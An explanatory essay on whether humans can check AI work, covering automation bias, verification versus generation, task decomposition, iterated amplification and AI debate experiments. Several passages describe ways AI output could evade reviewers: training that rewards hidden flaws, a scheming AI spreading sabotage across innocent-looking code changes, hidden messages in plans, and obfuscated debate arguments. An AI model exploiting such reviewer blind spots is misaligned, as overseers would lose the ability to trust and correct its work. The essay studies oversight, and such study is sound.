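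How well people check also depends on their working conditions. Mosier and colleagues (1996), cited by Bodkin and colleagues, found in an experiment that people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias. An engineer whose name is on a code change has more at stake than a freelancer answering questions about Lojban. She can also run the code, which often gives a clearer answer than twenty minutes of web searching.

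But experts miss errors too. The bugs behind past incidents on Anthropic's chat site were missed by engineers whom the company ranks among the best in the world at building such systems. Experts also need time to use what they know, and at the company with the "2x mandate" the number of pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled. Reviews of other research found that automation bias gets worse when people have more to think about at once, so an overloaded expert may behave more like the participants in these experiments.

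Companies could measure how well their own experts check AI work. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan and colleagues (2026) propose that AI developers record how much human and automated review each discovered defect had received, and track how long the serious ones took to find. Bodkin and colleagues object that such figures arrive late. The figures would also leave out defects that nobody has found, which would reveal the most about how well people are checking.

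## Is checking work easier than doing it?

The hope that people can remain the final check on AI work rests largely on the idea that judging an answer takes less effort than producing it. For example, someone working by hand to find the two primes that multiply to 8,633 might try 23 smaller primes before reaching 89 and finding that the other factor is 97. Checking that answer takes one multiplication. The gap widens as the numbers grow. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (Cook, 2024) gives the example of recovering two 1,000-digit primes from their product. Checking a proposed pair takes a split second, but finding the pair is practically impossible, and internet security depends on this.

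Computer scientists call a yes-or-no question an NP problem if every "yes" has a certificate, a piece of evidence that a computer can check quickly. For the question "Does this sudoku have a solution?", the certificate is a completed grid. "Quickly" means in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Most computer scientists believe that some NP problems cannot be solved quickly, though nobody has proved it.

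The same asymmetry exists outside mathematics. Wei points out in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that a team of engineers may need years to write the code behind a site like Instagram, but anyone can quickly see whether the site is working.

These examples don't settle the question, because they all come from problems whose answers are easy to check. The alignment researcher John Wentworth makes this objection in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*. NP includes only such problems, so it is unsurprising that checking is easier than solving there. As a counterexample, he points out that it is easy to write a program that eventually stops, but no general procedure can tell, for every possible program, whether it will stop.

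### Showing a flaw and showing that there is none

Suppose an AI has written a program that takes two 64-bit numbers as input. A single pair of numbers on which the program fails is enough to show that it has a flaw, and anyone else can confirm the failure by running it on that pair. Showing by testing that the program has no flaw would mean trying all of the roughly 3 × 10^38 possible pairs, which would take around 10^22 years at a billion tests a second.

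Sometimes one argument covers every case. For example, a program with no loops or recursive calls must eventually stop, so a reader can tell without running it that it will. Formal proof extends this approach to harder properties. But the claim that a program has no flaws is also about every case, and usually nobody has a short proof of it.

AI reviewers help much more with finding flaws than with ruling them out. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Jan Leike says that if a language model points out a possible bug, he can judge whether it is real far more easily than he could have found it. An engineer could keep asking for bugs and fixing them until the model found no more, but she would still be relying on it to have found them all.

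Complexity theory has a counterpart to NP, called co-NP, for questions whose "no" answers have proofs that can be checked quickly. The question of whether a lorry can visit 500 towns in under 10,000 kilometres is not known to be in co-NP. A short enough route proves a "yes", but nobody knows a general way to give a short proof of a "no", because the proof has to rule out every route.

Most safety claims are of this harder type. "This model will not deceive its overseers" covers every situation the model might meet, and a single deception would refute it. A commenter on *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* similarly compares checking that a plan contains no hidden message to a problem in co-NP. The commenter suspects it's even harder to check whether a series of actions is the first half of a plan to take over the world. A checker would have to consider what could follow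 each action, much as a chess player considers the replies to each move.

Even experts with plenty of time can miss a flaw that is easy to show. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring regions match. Mathematicians accepted it for eleven years, until Percy Heawood found a case where the argument failed.

### Wentworth against Christiano

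Paul Christiano is the best-known defender of the view that checking work is easier than doing it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist about AI, doubts that people could verify alignment research done by AI. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano calls that doubt probably wrong and clearly overconfident. He writes that in research and development, "verification is much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain".

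The post gives little argument for this, but Christiano gave several examples when a reader asked for them. A mediocre computer scientist can recognise an important new idea that she could never have had. For physicists, confirming that general relativity explains their observations is much easier than inventing the theory would have been. People who can run experiments on a quantum computer can tell whether it works without knowing how to build one. He thinks the same is true of philosophy and alignment ideas, though he admits the evidence there is less objective.

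Wentworth thinks it is badly mistaken to assume that checking work is easier than doing it. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, he argues that a client who can't do the work often doesn't know what to look for. He expects that if he closely researched any one product in his house, he would usually find a flaw he would have paid to fix. Because buyers don't notice these flaws, manufacturers have little reason to remove them. A badly placed screen, for instance, makes its owner's neck sore hours later, and she may not connect the two. Wentworth expects people who delegate alignment research to AI to end up with work that is bad in equally unobvious ways.

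Wentworth argues that a client who knows too little to check an expert's work can't solve the problem by hiring somebody else to check it. The example is a comic video in which a client orders a drawing of some lines without understanding lines, colour or geometry. If she outsources learning about them and promises to check the expert's plan for verifying the work, she still needs that knowledge to judge the plan. She would do better to learn to draw. Wentworth likewise thinks people will be able to delegate more alignment research as they come to understand alignment better themselves.

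Several commenters accuse Wentworth of answering a claim Christiano never made. One, who says he shares Christiano's perspective, points out that "checking is easier than doing" is different from "checking is easy". A fridge may have faults its buyer will never notice, but building a better one would be even harder for her. Another commenter notes that he can tell a bottle is watertight without knowing how to make one. People rely on such judgments all the time, and are much better off than if they had to make everything themselves.

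This defence is a good one, but it shows only that checking is faster than doing. A reviewer with fixed hours may still not have enough time to check everything. The OpenAI researcher manages almost six eight-hour days of AI work each day. If checking takes a tenth as long as doing, she needs nearly five hours a day for it. If it takes a quarter as long, she needs nearly twelve.

Wentworth also responds to the watertight bottle example, arguing that a buyer can easily outsource the properties she can check, so the ones she can't check become the main obstacle. He argues that a single uncheckable property of an AI system is enough to block safe delegation if people's survival depends on it. His candidates include whether the system is strategically deceptive and whether its idea of "human" or "dead" would carry over to new situations as ours does. He still sees a significant chance that people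 will successfully outsource most alignment work, but doesn't expect it to be the usual result.

The two sides also disagree about what to do with work that is hard to judge. In the discussion under Wentworth's post, Christiano's side would send it back. If a client asks for a program that stops and can't tell whether the one she receives will, she can demand one that obviously does. Wentworth objects that this protects her only when she knows she is unsure. A producer who wanted to fool her would look for work that seemed obviously right but was wrong.

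The next reply is that someone could still expose the trick to her. Its author cites a contest in which programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking C code. He looked at some of the results and found that laypeople could recognise the attacks fairly quickly once somebody pointed them out. Wentworth responds that people would mostly fail to notice the cases that are too hard to recognise, so not having seen any proves little. The reply is that researchers can study cases where the truth eventually comes out, such as when someone breaks into a system through a disputed weakness, and measure whether experts need an hour or a hundred hours to understand the weakness.

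That experiment would be useful. Christiano's side is right that exposing a trick is often much easier than inventing it, but the argument depends on someone finding the trick and having reason to point it out. If only another AI can find it, people are relying on that AI to report it.

### What gets past a good reviewer

Sending work back until something passes has another problem, even if nobody is trying to deceive anyone. Suppose a reviewer approves all sound work and only 5% of flawed work. This assumption is generous, given how many of the AI's errors people missed in the experiments described earlier.

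If 10% of 1,000 submissions are sound, a reviewer who approves every sound submission and 5% of flawed ones will approve 100 sound submissions and 45 flawed ones, so about 31% of what she approves is flawed. If only 1% are sound, she will approve 10 sound submissions and about 50 flawed ones, so about 83% of what she approves is flawed, even though her skill is the same.

| Share of submissions that are sound | Sound work approved, per 1,000 | Flawed work approved, per 1,000 | Flawed share of approved work |
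|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 25 | about 5% |
| 10% | 100 | 45 | about 31% |
| 1% | 10 | about 50 | about 83% |

Her review still helps. In the last case, only 1% of all submissions are sound, compared with about 17% of those she approves. But to keep flawed work below 1% of what she approves, she could miss only about one flawed submission in 10,000. On hard problems that nobody yet knows how to solve, most attempts fail, so a reviewer who looks excellent can still approve mostly flawed work.

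If a second reviewer also missed 5% of flawed work, but made mistakes independently of the first, only 0.25% of flawed work would get past both. The flawed share of approved work in the last case would fall from 83% to about 20%. The second reviewer would add nothing if both missed the same flawed work.

### When the AI learns what the reviewer approves

The calculation treats the 5% of flaws a reviewer misses as fixed, but training an AI to win her approval raises that share. She usually catches some kinds of flaws nearly every time and overlooks others, so the training rewards work whose flaws are the kinds she overlooks.

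Suppose that 10% of the AI's attempts are sound and, for simplicity, that the reviewer always catches 95% of the flawed ones and never catches the rest. Out of 1,000 attempts, 100 are sound, 855 have flaws she sees and 45 have flaws she doesn't. Reinforcement learning trains away the flaws she sees, but it rewards the 45 flawed attempts she misses exactly as much as the 100 sound ones, because she approves both.

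If training removed all the visible flaws and made the two approved kinds more common in equal proportion, 1,000 attempts after training would contain about 690 sound ones and 310 with hidden flaws. The share of sound work would have risen from 10% to 69%, but the reviewer would approve everything. Her miss rate would have risen from 5% to 100% without any change in her ability, and she would have no rejected work from which to notice a problem.

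In this example, the flawed share of approved work stays at 31% only because training favours sound work and convincing but flawed work equally. The share could change even if the AI isn't scheming. If the AI can produce flawed work that looks convincing more easily than sound work, training may lead it to the flawed kind more often, and the share will rise. The share could also fall, if learning to avoid visible mistakes teaches the AI to avoid hidden ones.

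Christiano accepts much of this danger. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, he writes that there is probably no reward signal that people should be happy to let an arbitrarily capable AI optimise as hard as it can. He is most hopeful about methods in which the source of the reward becomes more capable alongside the AI in training. His examples from ordinary research therefore offer only limited reassurance. Physicists want to persuade their reviewers, but they have not been through millions of rounds of training on what those reviewers approve.

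### What makes checking cheap

A clear criterion does the most to make work easier to check. Wentworth says he could not write down a test for which fridge best fits his long-term values. Even if an AI gave him a mathematical proof that one fridge was best, he could not check it, because he doesn't understand his values well enough to tell whether the proof describes them correctly.

Quick feedback can make up for a reviewer's lack of expertise. For example, someone who couldn't build a quantum computer can still test one. Without quick feedback, even the person who did the work may be unable to judge it. Wentworth imagines 100 workers on an expensive project that gets only one attempt and fails if any of them makes a mistake. One worker builds a backup connector as well as he can, and the product fails. He may never learn whether his connector was at fault, because finding the cause could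 be a large and costly project in itself.

How hard work is to check may also depend on what the producer hands over. Anyone with a computer can multiply two large primes to make a number with exactly two prime factors. A reviewer who sees only that number will find it very hard to confirm that it has exactly two, but one who is also given the factors can do so almost at once. The factors act as a certificate, a short piece of evidence that makes the claim easy to check, and a client can refuse work that comes without one.

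Checking is easiest when the reviewer doesn't need to know what the producer left out. If an AI tells a researcher that her paper lacks an important idea, she can usually see whether it is right, but to disprove a claim that nothing is missing, she has to think of the missing idea herself.

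## Can expert work be broken into pieces that people can check?

Decomposition might let a group check work that no single reviewer could. Somebody splits the question into smaller ones, people or AI systems answer them, people check each answer, and somebody combines the answers into a verdict on the whole. If a smaller question is still too hard, it can be split again. People remain the final check only if they can judge both the parts and how those parts fit together.

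### Checking a report on a dam

Suppose an AI system has written a 300-page report concluding that a dam can survive a once-in-1,000-years flood. The report cites 400 sources, contains 90 calculations and relies on 5,000 lines of simulation code. No engineer has time to check all of it.

The citations are easy to check separately. A reviewer can open one source and see whether it supports the sentence that cites it without knowing much about dams. At ten minutes per citation, checking them all would take about 67 hours, so ten people could finish in a day. An engineer can redo each calculation from its stated inputs. Programmers can run each part of the code on cases with known answers, such as a reservoir that no water flows into, and then test the parts together.

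The question "Is this the right model of the river?" is harder to split into pieces that people can check. The report estimates the flood from 80 years of measurements and assumes that the river will keep behaving as it did. Reviewers could ask whether rainfall has changed or whether anyone has cleared the forest upstream, and hydrologists could probably answer. But somebody has to decide how much each answer matters and whether the list of questions is complete, which takes much the same expertise as answering the original question.

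The main danger to a dam may be something other than the size of the flood. In 2017 part of the main spillway at Oroville Dam in California broke up at a flow far below its design capacity, after water got underneath the concrete. A perfect check of the flood calculations would not have revealed that weakness.

### Iterated amplification

In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) proposed iterated amplification, a way to train AI on tasks that no person can do or judge alone, such as designing a transit system. The method rests on the hope that many small tasks, each of which an ordinary person can do, can together match or exceed what an expert could do.

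A person answers a question by putting smaller questions to several copies of an AI model. To compare two transit designs, she might ask which is more useful, which costs more and what could go wrong with each. She combines the replies into an answer, and the model learns to give that answer directly. At first the model's replies are random and she does all the work. Once it can answer easy questions, she can use it to answer slightly harder ones, which it then learns to answer too. If all goes well, the model ends up approximating an enormous team of copies of her, in which each copy handles only a small step.

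Splitting a task among copies of a model can be useful even if it is inefficient. If ten copies working together do 10% better than one, training can still improve the model. Christiano and colleagues point out that human organisations often outperform individuals, even though people have conflicting interests and the copies would not.

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five computational puzzles, such as finding the distance between two points in a network. The model learned almost as quickly as one trained on the correct answers. A second model needed tens of thousands of examples to learn to imitate the splitting and combining, whereas learning the puzzles directly took tens of millions. The smaller number matters if a person has to supply the examples. In these tests, however, a hand-written program took the person's place, so the puzzles had to be ones that a program could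 split. They acknowledge that the results "don't shed any light on whether humans can decompose interesting real world tasks".

The finished model also answers in a single step, and it may use a different method from the one the person used. Someone who receives its verdict on a transit design has no pieces to inspect unless she asks for a new breakdown. Iterated amplification might produce a trustworthy model, but it does not by itself give people a way to check the model's answers.

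### Early experiments with people

In late 2018 Ought, a non-profit research organisation, tested whether people can split real problems (Goldhaber and Evans, *Solving math problems by relay*). Programmers each spent ten minutes on a mathematical puzzle, then passed their notes and code to someone who had not seen the puzzle before. One player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per puzzle. Together, the 103 volunteers spent 48 hours on 40 puzzles and solved four.

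A chain of 41 players failed to solve one puzzle, probably because nobody could find a single wrong line of code in a ten-minute turn. One participant recalled spending a whole turn reading ten pages of notes that gave no clear next step. He made the most progress when an earlier player had left a self-contained task, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. The organisers drew no firm conclusion because the choice of puzzles, the teams or the software could each explain the poor result. Players had also spread themselves across many puzzles, and only 25 puzzles had chains of more than five people.

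Ought (2020) then tested whether people could check an argument in pieces. An expert read a whole film review, made a clearly true or clearly false claim about it, and argued for the claim with smaller claims and short quotations. A second expert picked quotations that undermined the argument. Judges who had not read the review each saw one step and estimated how likely it was to hold. A claim passed only if the judges accepted every step.

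Under the best settings, this worked well as a cautious filter. The judges accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and only one of the 25 false ones. But Ought chose those settings after seeing the results, and judges disagreed widely about the same step. Under another reasonable setting, only 60% of the accepted claims were true, compared with about half of all the claims.

OpenAI tried decomposition on a larger scale by training GPT-3 to summarise novels (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021, *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*). The training books averaged over 100,000 words, but the model could take in only about 1,500 at a time, so it summarised short sections, then groups of those summaries, and so on until one summary remained. People could judge any step by comparing two summaries of the same short text. Having them read whole books would have cost more than 50 times as much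 per judgment.

To test the final summaries, Wu and colleagues had two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020, write their own summaries and rate the model's from 1 to 7. More than 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 and more than 15% scored 5, and human summaries sometimes received those scores too. On average, though, the model's summaries were much worse than the human ones, and they often read like lists of events. They also scored lower than the summaries at any individual step, because errors from every level added up.

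Current models can process a whole novel at once, so nobody would need this method for novels now. But a human reviewer with only an hour still can't read the whole novel, and would have the same reasons to check it in pieces.

### When an AI does the splitting

In more recent trials, the AI has divided the work itself. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, 191 questions on which it had low confidence. The model split each question into about nine parts, answered them, and sent the parts on which it had the least confidence to members of the public. It then combined all the answers.

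Accuracy rose by 10 percentage points on fact-finding questions, 18 on very hard academic questions and 25 on questions about long texts. For the long texts, people received only 0.5% of the parts, so human checking probably contributed little to that gain. Accuracy fell by about 42 points on graduate-level science questions, but that result comes from at most 15 questions.

The method made no difference on three sets of questions about deception. If an AI's conversation was about gardening, GPT-5-mini wrote smaller questions about gardening and none about whether the AI was behaving suspiciously. A reviewer could answer every question correctly and still miss the deception, so people were not the final check.

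*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger trial with 416 people and nearly 4,000 questions relevant to AI safety. Google's Gemini split the questions into parts, answered those it was confident about and left the rest to the person, who could also edit its answers. Majority answers from groups of three people were right 62.5% of the time without this help and 64.5% with it.

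But the groups' accuracy fell from 36.2% to 21.8% on the questions that Gemini got wrong by itself, where a human check matters most. Accuracy on unsafe plans by AI agents also fell, from 89.7% to 84.9%. Shi and colleagues caution that they did not isolate the effect of the help. On one set of questions, Gemini had filled in 96% of the parts, so people were mostly reading its answers, and the drop may be due more to automation bias than to the splitting.

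Work can also be divided by specialism. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) proposes using experts who can't answer a question but can rule out a wrong answer. A heart specialist, for example, may not know what a patient has but can tell that it isn't heart disease. Suppose an AI picks one of ten diagnoses for each patient, and a specialist rules out one of the nine wrong ones, chosen at random. When the AI is wrong, it will have picked the ruled-out diagnosis a ninth of the time. So if it picks the ruled-out diagnosis for 2% of patients, it is wrong about 18% of the time.

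This lets people measure an AI's accuracy on questions that none of them can answer. But they can't use it to find out which of the AI's other answers are wrong, and it requires a fixed list of possible answers. Nobody has such a list for a question like which model of a river is right.

### What the parts can hide

Reviewers who check each part of a work separately can miss properties of the whole. Wu and colleagues give the example of a novel in which resentment is a major theme but builds through details too small to appear in any chapter summary. In software, one engineer might approve a change that saves a model's reasoning to a file, and another might approve a change that lets the reward code read that file. Each change looks harmless alone, but together they expose the reasoning to the reward code. A scheming AI could deliberately spread sabotage across changes in this way.

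Missing evidence is especially easy to overlook. In Ought's experiment, it helped explain eight of the nine false claims that got through under one setting. One claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread despite a ban in China. The supporting points showed that the film was political and that the reviewer was excited to see it spread, but not that he was excited about its politics. He cared about its artistic take on history. The opposing expert could reply only with quotations, and no quotation from the review could show that this evidence was missing.

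Errors also arise in how the pieces fit together. In a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a character asks for the heroine's hand for a dance. GPT-3, given only that passage, summarised it as a marriage proposal. Those summaries were then combined into higher-level ones, which reviewers compared only with the earlier summaries, not with the book, so they could have approved a summary that faithfully repeated the mistake. Engineers make similar mistakes. NASA lost its Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because one team's software reported thruster data in imperial units and another team's software treated the data as metric.

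Some expertise is hard to divide because it takes years to learn. If a group of people who had never read a quantum mechanics textbook attempted its hardest exercise, with ten minutes each, they would first need explanations of the exercise's terms, then explanations of the terms in those explanations. Supporters of decomposition can reply that a large enough tree of small tasks could in effect rebuild the textbook, and that AI could make such trees practical, but no experiment has come close to doing this. Experts also know things they can't put into words. An experienced inspector may see that a damp patch on a dam looks wrong before she can say why, so she can't turn what she knows into a question for somebody else.

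Splitting a task can leave pieces that still need an expert. For example, judging whether the next AI system is scheming might involve deciding how much can be inferred about it from an experiment on a different, deliberately flawed model. Bowkis and colleagues object that existing proposals assume one person can answer each part clearly and correctly, when experts will probably keep disagreeing about some parts. Splitting still helps if each part is easier than the whole, but they consider it an open question how often that is true in alignment research. Combining the answers is even harder when they share assumptions.

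Finally, whoever divides the work into smaller questions also decides which questions get left out. Christiano and colleagues expect that very capable models might eventually choose the smaller questions too. People could guard against omissions by writing their own list of questions before they see the AI's, or by asking every reviewer to consider the original question as well. In the gardening conversation, someone would then at least have considered whether the AI was being deceptive. These precautions work only if people know enough to notice what the AI's list leaves out.

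### A thousand steps

Even a good split can fail if it produces too many pieces. Suppose a conclusion requires 1,000 steps to be correct, and each has a one in 1,000 chance of containing an undetected error. If the errors are independent, the chance that all the steps are correct is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%. To raise it to 95%, reviewers would have to cut the chance of an undetected error to about one in 20,000 per step.

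EleutherAI's *Factored cognition* shows errors accumulating in this way in an early language model. When GPT-3 worked through nested arithmetic problems one step at a time, it got 66% right with one level of nesting, 39% with two and 17% with three. Splitting the problems was still far better than answering in one step, which got 15%, 4% and under 2% right.

Extra reviewers can help a great deal. If an AI makes an error in 2% of steps and a reviewer misses 5% of those errors, 0.1% of steps contain an undetected error, as in the example above. A second reviewer who independently missed 5% of errors would cut that to 0.005% and raise the chance that the whole work has no undetected errors from 37% to 95%.

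The calculation is too pessimistic for work that can tolerate some errors. Most of the 400 citations in the dam report could be wrong without changing its conclusion, and an engineer who reached the same result by a second method would not need every step of the first to be right. Reviewers should therefore find out early which steps the conclusion depends on, though an AI's claim about this is weak evidence.

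### How people already divide checking

No single person checks every part of an airliner or all of a large company's accounts, yet planes rarely crash and most audits are reliable. Dividing the checking among many people might therefore work for AI output too.

One of the most ambitious examples in mathematics is the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of a certain kind of symmetry. The proof took about 100 mathematicians and more than 10,000 pages. Most of the mathematicians relied on results they had not checked themselves. Specialists announced in the early 1980s that the proof was complete, but one case depended on an unfinished manuscript. Two mathematicians published the missing part, more than 1,000 pages long, in 2004. Trusting each other's work let mathematicians prove a theorem that the field now accepts, but it also hid the gap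 for years, because each specialist could assume somebody else had filled it.

Accountants rely less on trust. Auditors check a sample of transactions and ask the bank directly to confirm balances. Double-entry bookkeeping records every amount twice, so many slips show up as totals that don't match. Companies also have one employee approve payments and another record them, which prevents much fraud unless the two conspire. Dividing work among copies of one AI model gives much weaker protection, because their shared training may lead them to make the same mistakes or pursue the same hidden goal without conspiring.

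Engineers test parts separately and then test the assembled product. Aircraft makers bend a wing until it breaks and fly prototypes before any passengers board. These tests can catch faults that no one could have found by reviewing a single part, and investigators learn from the crashes that still happen.

Science also depends on repeated tests. Bowkis and colleagues argue that these tests correct bad judgments well in physics, where hypotheses are easy to test, but less well in psychology, where they are not. They think alignment research is in a worse position than either field because the correction may come too late.

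So the success of divided checking elsewhere is only partly reassuring. Human specialists could still trust each other when they check AI work, as they do now. But when the specialists are AI systems, people can't simply trust them, because the checking was supposed to establish whether they should. Tests of the whole are still useful if people can run them safely and know what a good result looks like.

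### Which expert work splits well

Expert work splits well when people can state precisely what each part must deliver to the others and can test the assembled result. Much ordinary software meets these conditions, as do long calculations and financial audits. A legal brief splits only partly. Junior lawyers can check that every case it cites exists and supports the point, but the choice of argument depends on the whole dispute and on how a particular court tends to reason.

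Expert work is hardest to split into pieces when it requires someone to hold many considerations in mind at once or to notice what is missing. Examples include choosing a research direction and deciding whether an AI agent's behaviour over several months suggests a hidden goal. Reviewers can check facts relevant to these judgments, but someone still has to make the judgments themselves.

Most large pieces of work contain both kinds, and dividing the work up can save scarce expert time even when an expert is still needed. If other people check the dam report's citations, the hydrologist has 67 more hours to check whether the report models the river correctly.

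## Can a human judge rely on AIs that criticise each other?

When work is split into pieces, someone still has to decide which pieces a person should look at. Debate gives that job to a second AI, which earns a reward for exposing flaws in the first AI's answer. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed the method as a way to train AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge directly. In this zero-sum game, two AIs take turns making short statements, and a person decides which of them gave the most true and useful information.

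### Narrowing a dispute to one number

Suppose a judge needs the total of 1,024 numbers but has time to look up only one of them. The first AI, Alice, claims that the total is 51,200. The second, Bob, objects. Alice must give a total for each half of the list, say 25,700 and 25,500. The judge confirms that these add up to 51,200, so if the total is wrong, at least one half must be wrong too. Bob disputes the first half. Alice splits it into two groups of 256 numbers and gives a total for each, Bob disputes one of those, and so on. After ten rounds they are arguing about a single number. Alice claims that the 389th number is 57, Bob claims that it is 50, and the judge looks it up.

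The judge has done ten additions and one lookup instead of 1,023 additions. A list of about a million numbers would take only ten more rounds.

Irving and colleagues also give an example without numbers, a debate about where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge hears only the line of argument on which each side thinks it can win, not a full list of pros and cons. If Alice switches to Hawaii, she loses, because she has conceded that Alaska was not the best answer.

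The method works only if lying is harder than refuting a lie. This is true for the sum because, if Alice's total is false, she must also give a false total for at least one half in every round, and Bob can find the false one by adding.

But the judge learns more when Bob's objection succeeds than when it fails. If the 389th number is 50, she knows without having to trust Bob that Alice made a false claim. If it is 57, she knows only that Bob's objection failed. Alice's total could still be wrong because of a number in a group that Bob didn't pick. To accept the total, the judge has to assume that Bob could find any error and wanted to.

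### What the theory promises

Irving and colleagues proved a theorem about which questions debate could let a judge settle. A judge who can only check answers quickly can settle NP questions, for which every "yes" has a short certificate. By watching a debate, the same judge could settle any question in PSPACE, the class of questions a computer can answer using memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's size, even if the computation would take longer than the universe will last. PSPACE includes questions about whether an enormous space of cases is free of flaws, and nobody knows a general way to write a short certificate that it is.

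The theorem assumes that both debaters play perfectly, which may take unlimited computing power, and that the judge never makes a mistake on the small question at the end. Irving and colleagues call these results "analogies only" and leave it to experiments to show whether debate works with people. In their first experiment, the judge was a program that had to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random, and 88.9% of the time when two debating programs chose them, one of them arguing for a wrong digit.

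Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) later tried to remove the need for unlimited computing power. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, they designed rules under which an honest debater can win with a feasible amount of computation, even against an opponent who uses vastly more. However, the debaters have to write out the whole argument in a form that a person could judge. For a large change to a codebase, that would mean documenting how and why every piece of the code works.

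### A flaw that neither side can find

Bob wins the dispute about the sum because he can add up each half himself. Suppose instead that he knows one bad number makes the total wrong but can't tell which half contains it. If he guesses in every round, he will reach the bad number in one debate out of 1,024. In the others, the judge looks up a correct number and Alice wins with a false total.

Someone can know that an answer is wrong without being able to find the mistake. For example, a quick test can show that a 617-digit number is the product of smaller numbers, although finding them is practically impossible. Alice might claim that the number has no smaller factors, and support this with two further claims, that it has none below some value X and none above it. Bob knows from the test that at least one of the two is false, but he can't reliably tell which. If he could, he could keep narrowing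 the range until he found a factor.

Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (2020) that the same thing happens in ordinary language. They had people debate physics problems, and had already found ways to stop several dishonest tactics. For example, a debater could no longer make a vague statement and decide later what it meant, because the opponent could question a copy of the debater who hadn't seen how the argument continued. But Barnes and Christiano found no fix for what they call obfuscated arguments, in which a long chain of reasoning contains a fatal error that neither debater can locate.

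A dishonest debater can build an obfuscated argument by picking a claim that would support her answer, sounds reasonable, and has about an even chance of being true even if her answer is wrong. She defends that claim with another of the same kind, and repeats this until she has either reached something true or collected enough false assumptions to prove almost anything. She doesn't know where the errors are, so questioning her won't reveal them.

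Honest arguments can look much like dishonest ones, so a judge can't solve the problem by distrusting long, intricate arguments. Barnes and Christiano wrote out less than half of two honest physics arguments, and each already had about 30 steps. The two sides disagreed by at most a few percentage points on individual steps, such as whether a claim was almost certain or 96% likely. A judge often needed to be at least 99% confident about a step to side with the honest debater.

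Barnes and Christiano concluded that people can trust a long argument only if it is small enough to search for a flaw or robust enough to survive a few flaws. Suppose an argument depends on 1,024 numbers and a judge checks 100 of them at random. If a single wrong number would ruin the conclusion, she has about a 10% chance of finding it. If the conclusion fails only when at least 50 numbers are wrong, she has a better than 99% chance of finding one of them. Barnes and Christiano believe that many important decisions can't be justified by either kind of argument.

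### Making the critic give odds

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changed the rules so that Bob no longer has to find the flaw. Alice breaks her claim into parts, and Bob estimates how likely each part is to be true. Alice must then pick an estimate she thinks is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that part.

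Suppose Alice's argument has ten parts, exactly one of which is false, and neither she nor Bob knows which. Bob gives each part a 10% chance of being false. Whichever part Alice picks is probably true, so Bob's estimate is off by only ten percentage points. Alice's reward depends on the size of his error, so it is small. If she hides the flaw the same way in the next round, he will be off by about one point and her reward will be even smaller.

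Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Bob with not much more computing power than a dishonest Alice can beat her on average, even if she hides the flaw in her argument so that neither of them can find it. In their proof, the upper bound on the computation Bob needs grows at least eightfold with each part added to a split, so the guarantee is useful only when Alice splits her claim into a few parts at a time.

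An honest Alice is guaranteed to win only under stricter conditions. She must be able to answer every part correctly, and her argument must be stable, meaning small changes in the odds of the parts can't greatly change the odds of the conclusion. For example, if two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, a quarter of those favourable studies would have to be flawed before most studies no longer supported the drug. The sum of 1,024 numbers is much more fragile, since a single wrong number can make the total wrong.

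Under these rules, Alice can lose with a true but fragile argument. This is safer than letting a false argument win, but it means the method rejects some sound work, perhaps including the long honest arguments that troubled Barnes and Christiano. A company in a hurry would be tempted to use the rejected work anyway.

The result is a proof about idealised debaters. An earlier version defined stability in a way that caused an error in the main theorem. Three of the authors found and fixed the error, and the corrected version dates from July 2026.

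### How well people judge debates

Early experiments with human judges compared debate with "consultancy", in which one adviser argues for an answer that is right only half the time. They include *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), by Julian Michael and colleagues, and a 2024 study by Khan and colleagues, in which judges did worse as the lone adviser got stronger. Later researchers cite both studies as evidence that an opponent can help judges who lack expertise or information.

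*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested whether debate helps people judge claims about COVID-19. Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after they read a debate, and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after a consultancy, in which a single AI advised them. The gap was wider among judges who started with mainstream beliefs about the disease, whose accuracy rose by about seven percentage points with debate and fell by about as much with consultancy. Even after reading a debate, judges overall were still wrong about three claims in ten.

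A newer experiment tested whether rhetorical tricks could mislead the judge. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people each judge one AI debate about a detective story. One side accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. In most debates, one side also used a trick such as needless jargon, extra length or a logical fallacy. The tricks moved verdicts by an average of 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them. The experiment was too small to show which tricks worked best.

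Speaking order seems to have mattered even more. Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. If the two orders were about equally common, as the design intended, judges were right about 52% of the time overall, barely better than chance.

Parts of the design made the task unusually hard. In each of the four stories, the innocent suspect was the one earlier readers had most often suspected, and the researchers kept only manipulated debates that had swayed at least one AI judge. More importantly, they added a trick to one side's speeches without changing the other side's, so the opponent could not expose it. A real opponent would have reason to expose the trick, and that might help. The 88 people who correctly identified which side was using a trick chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else.

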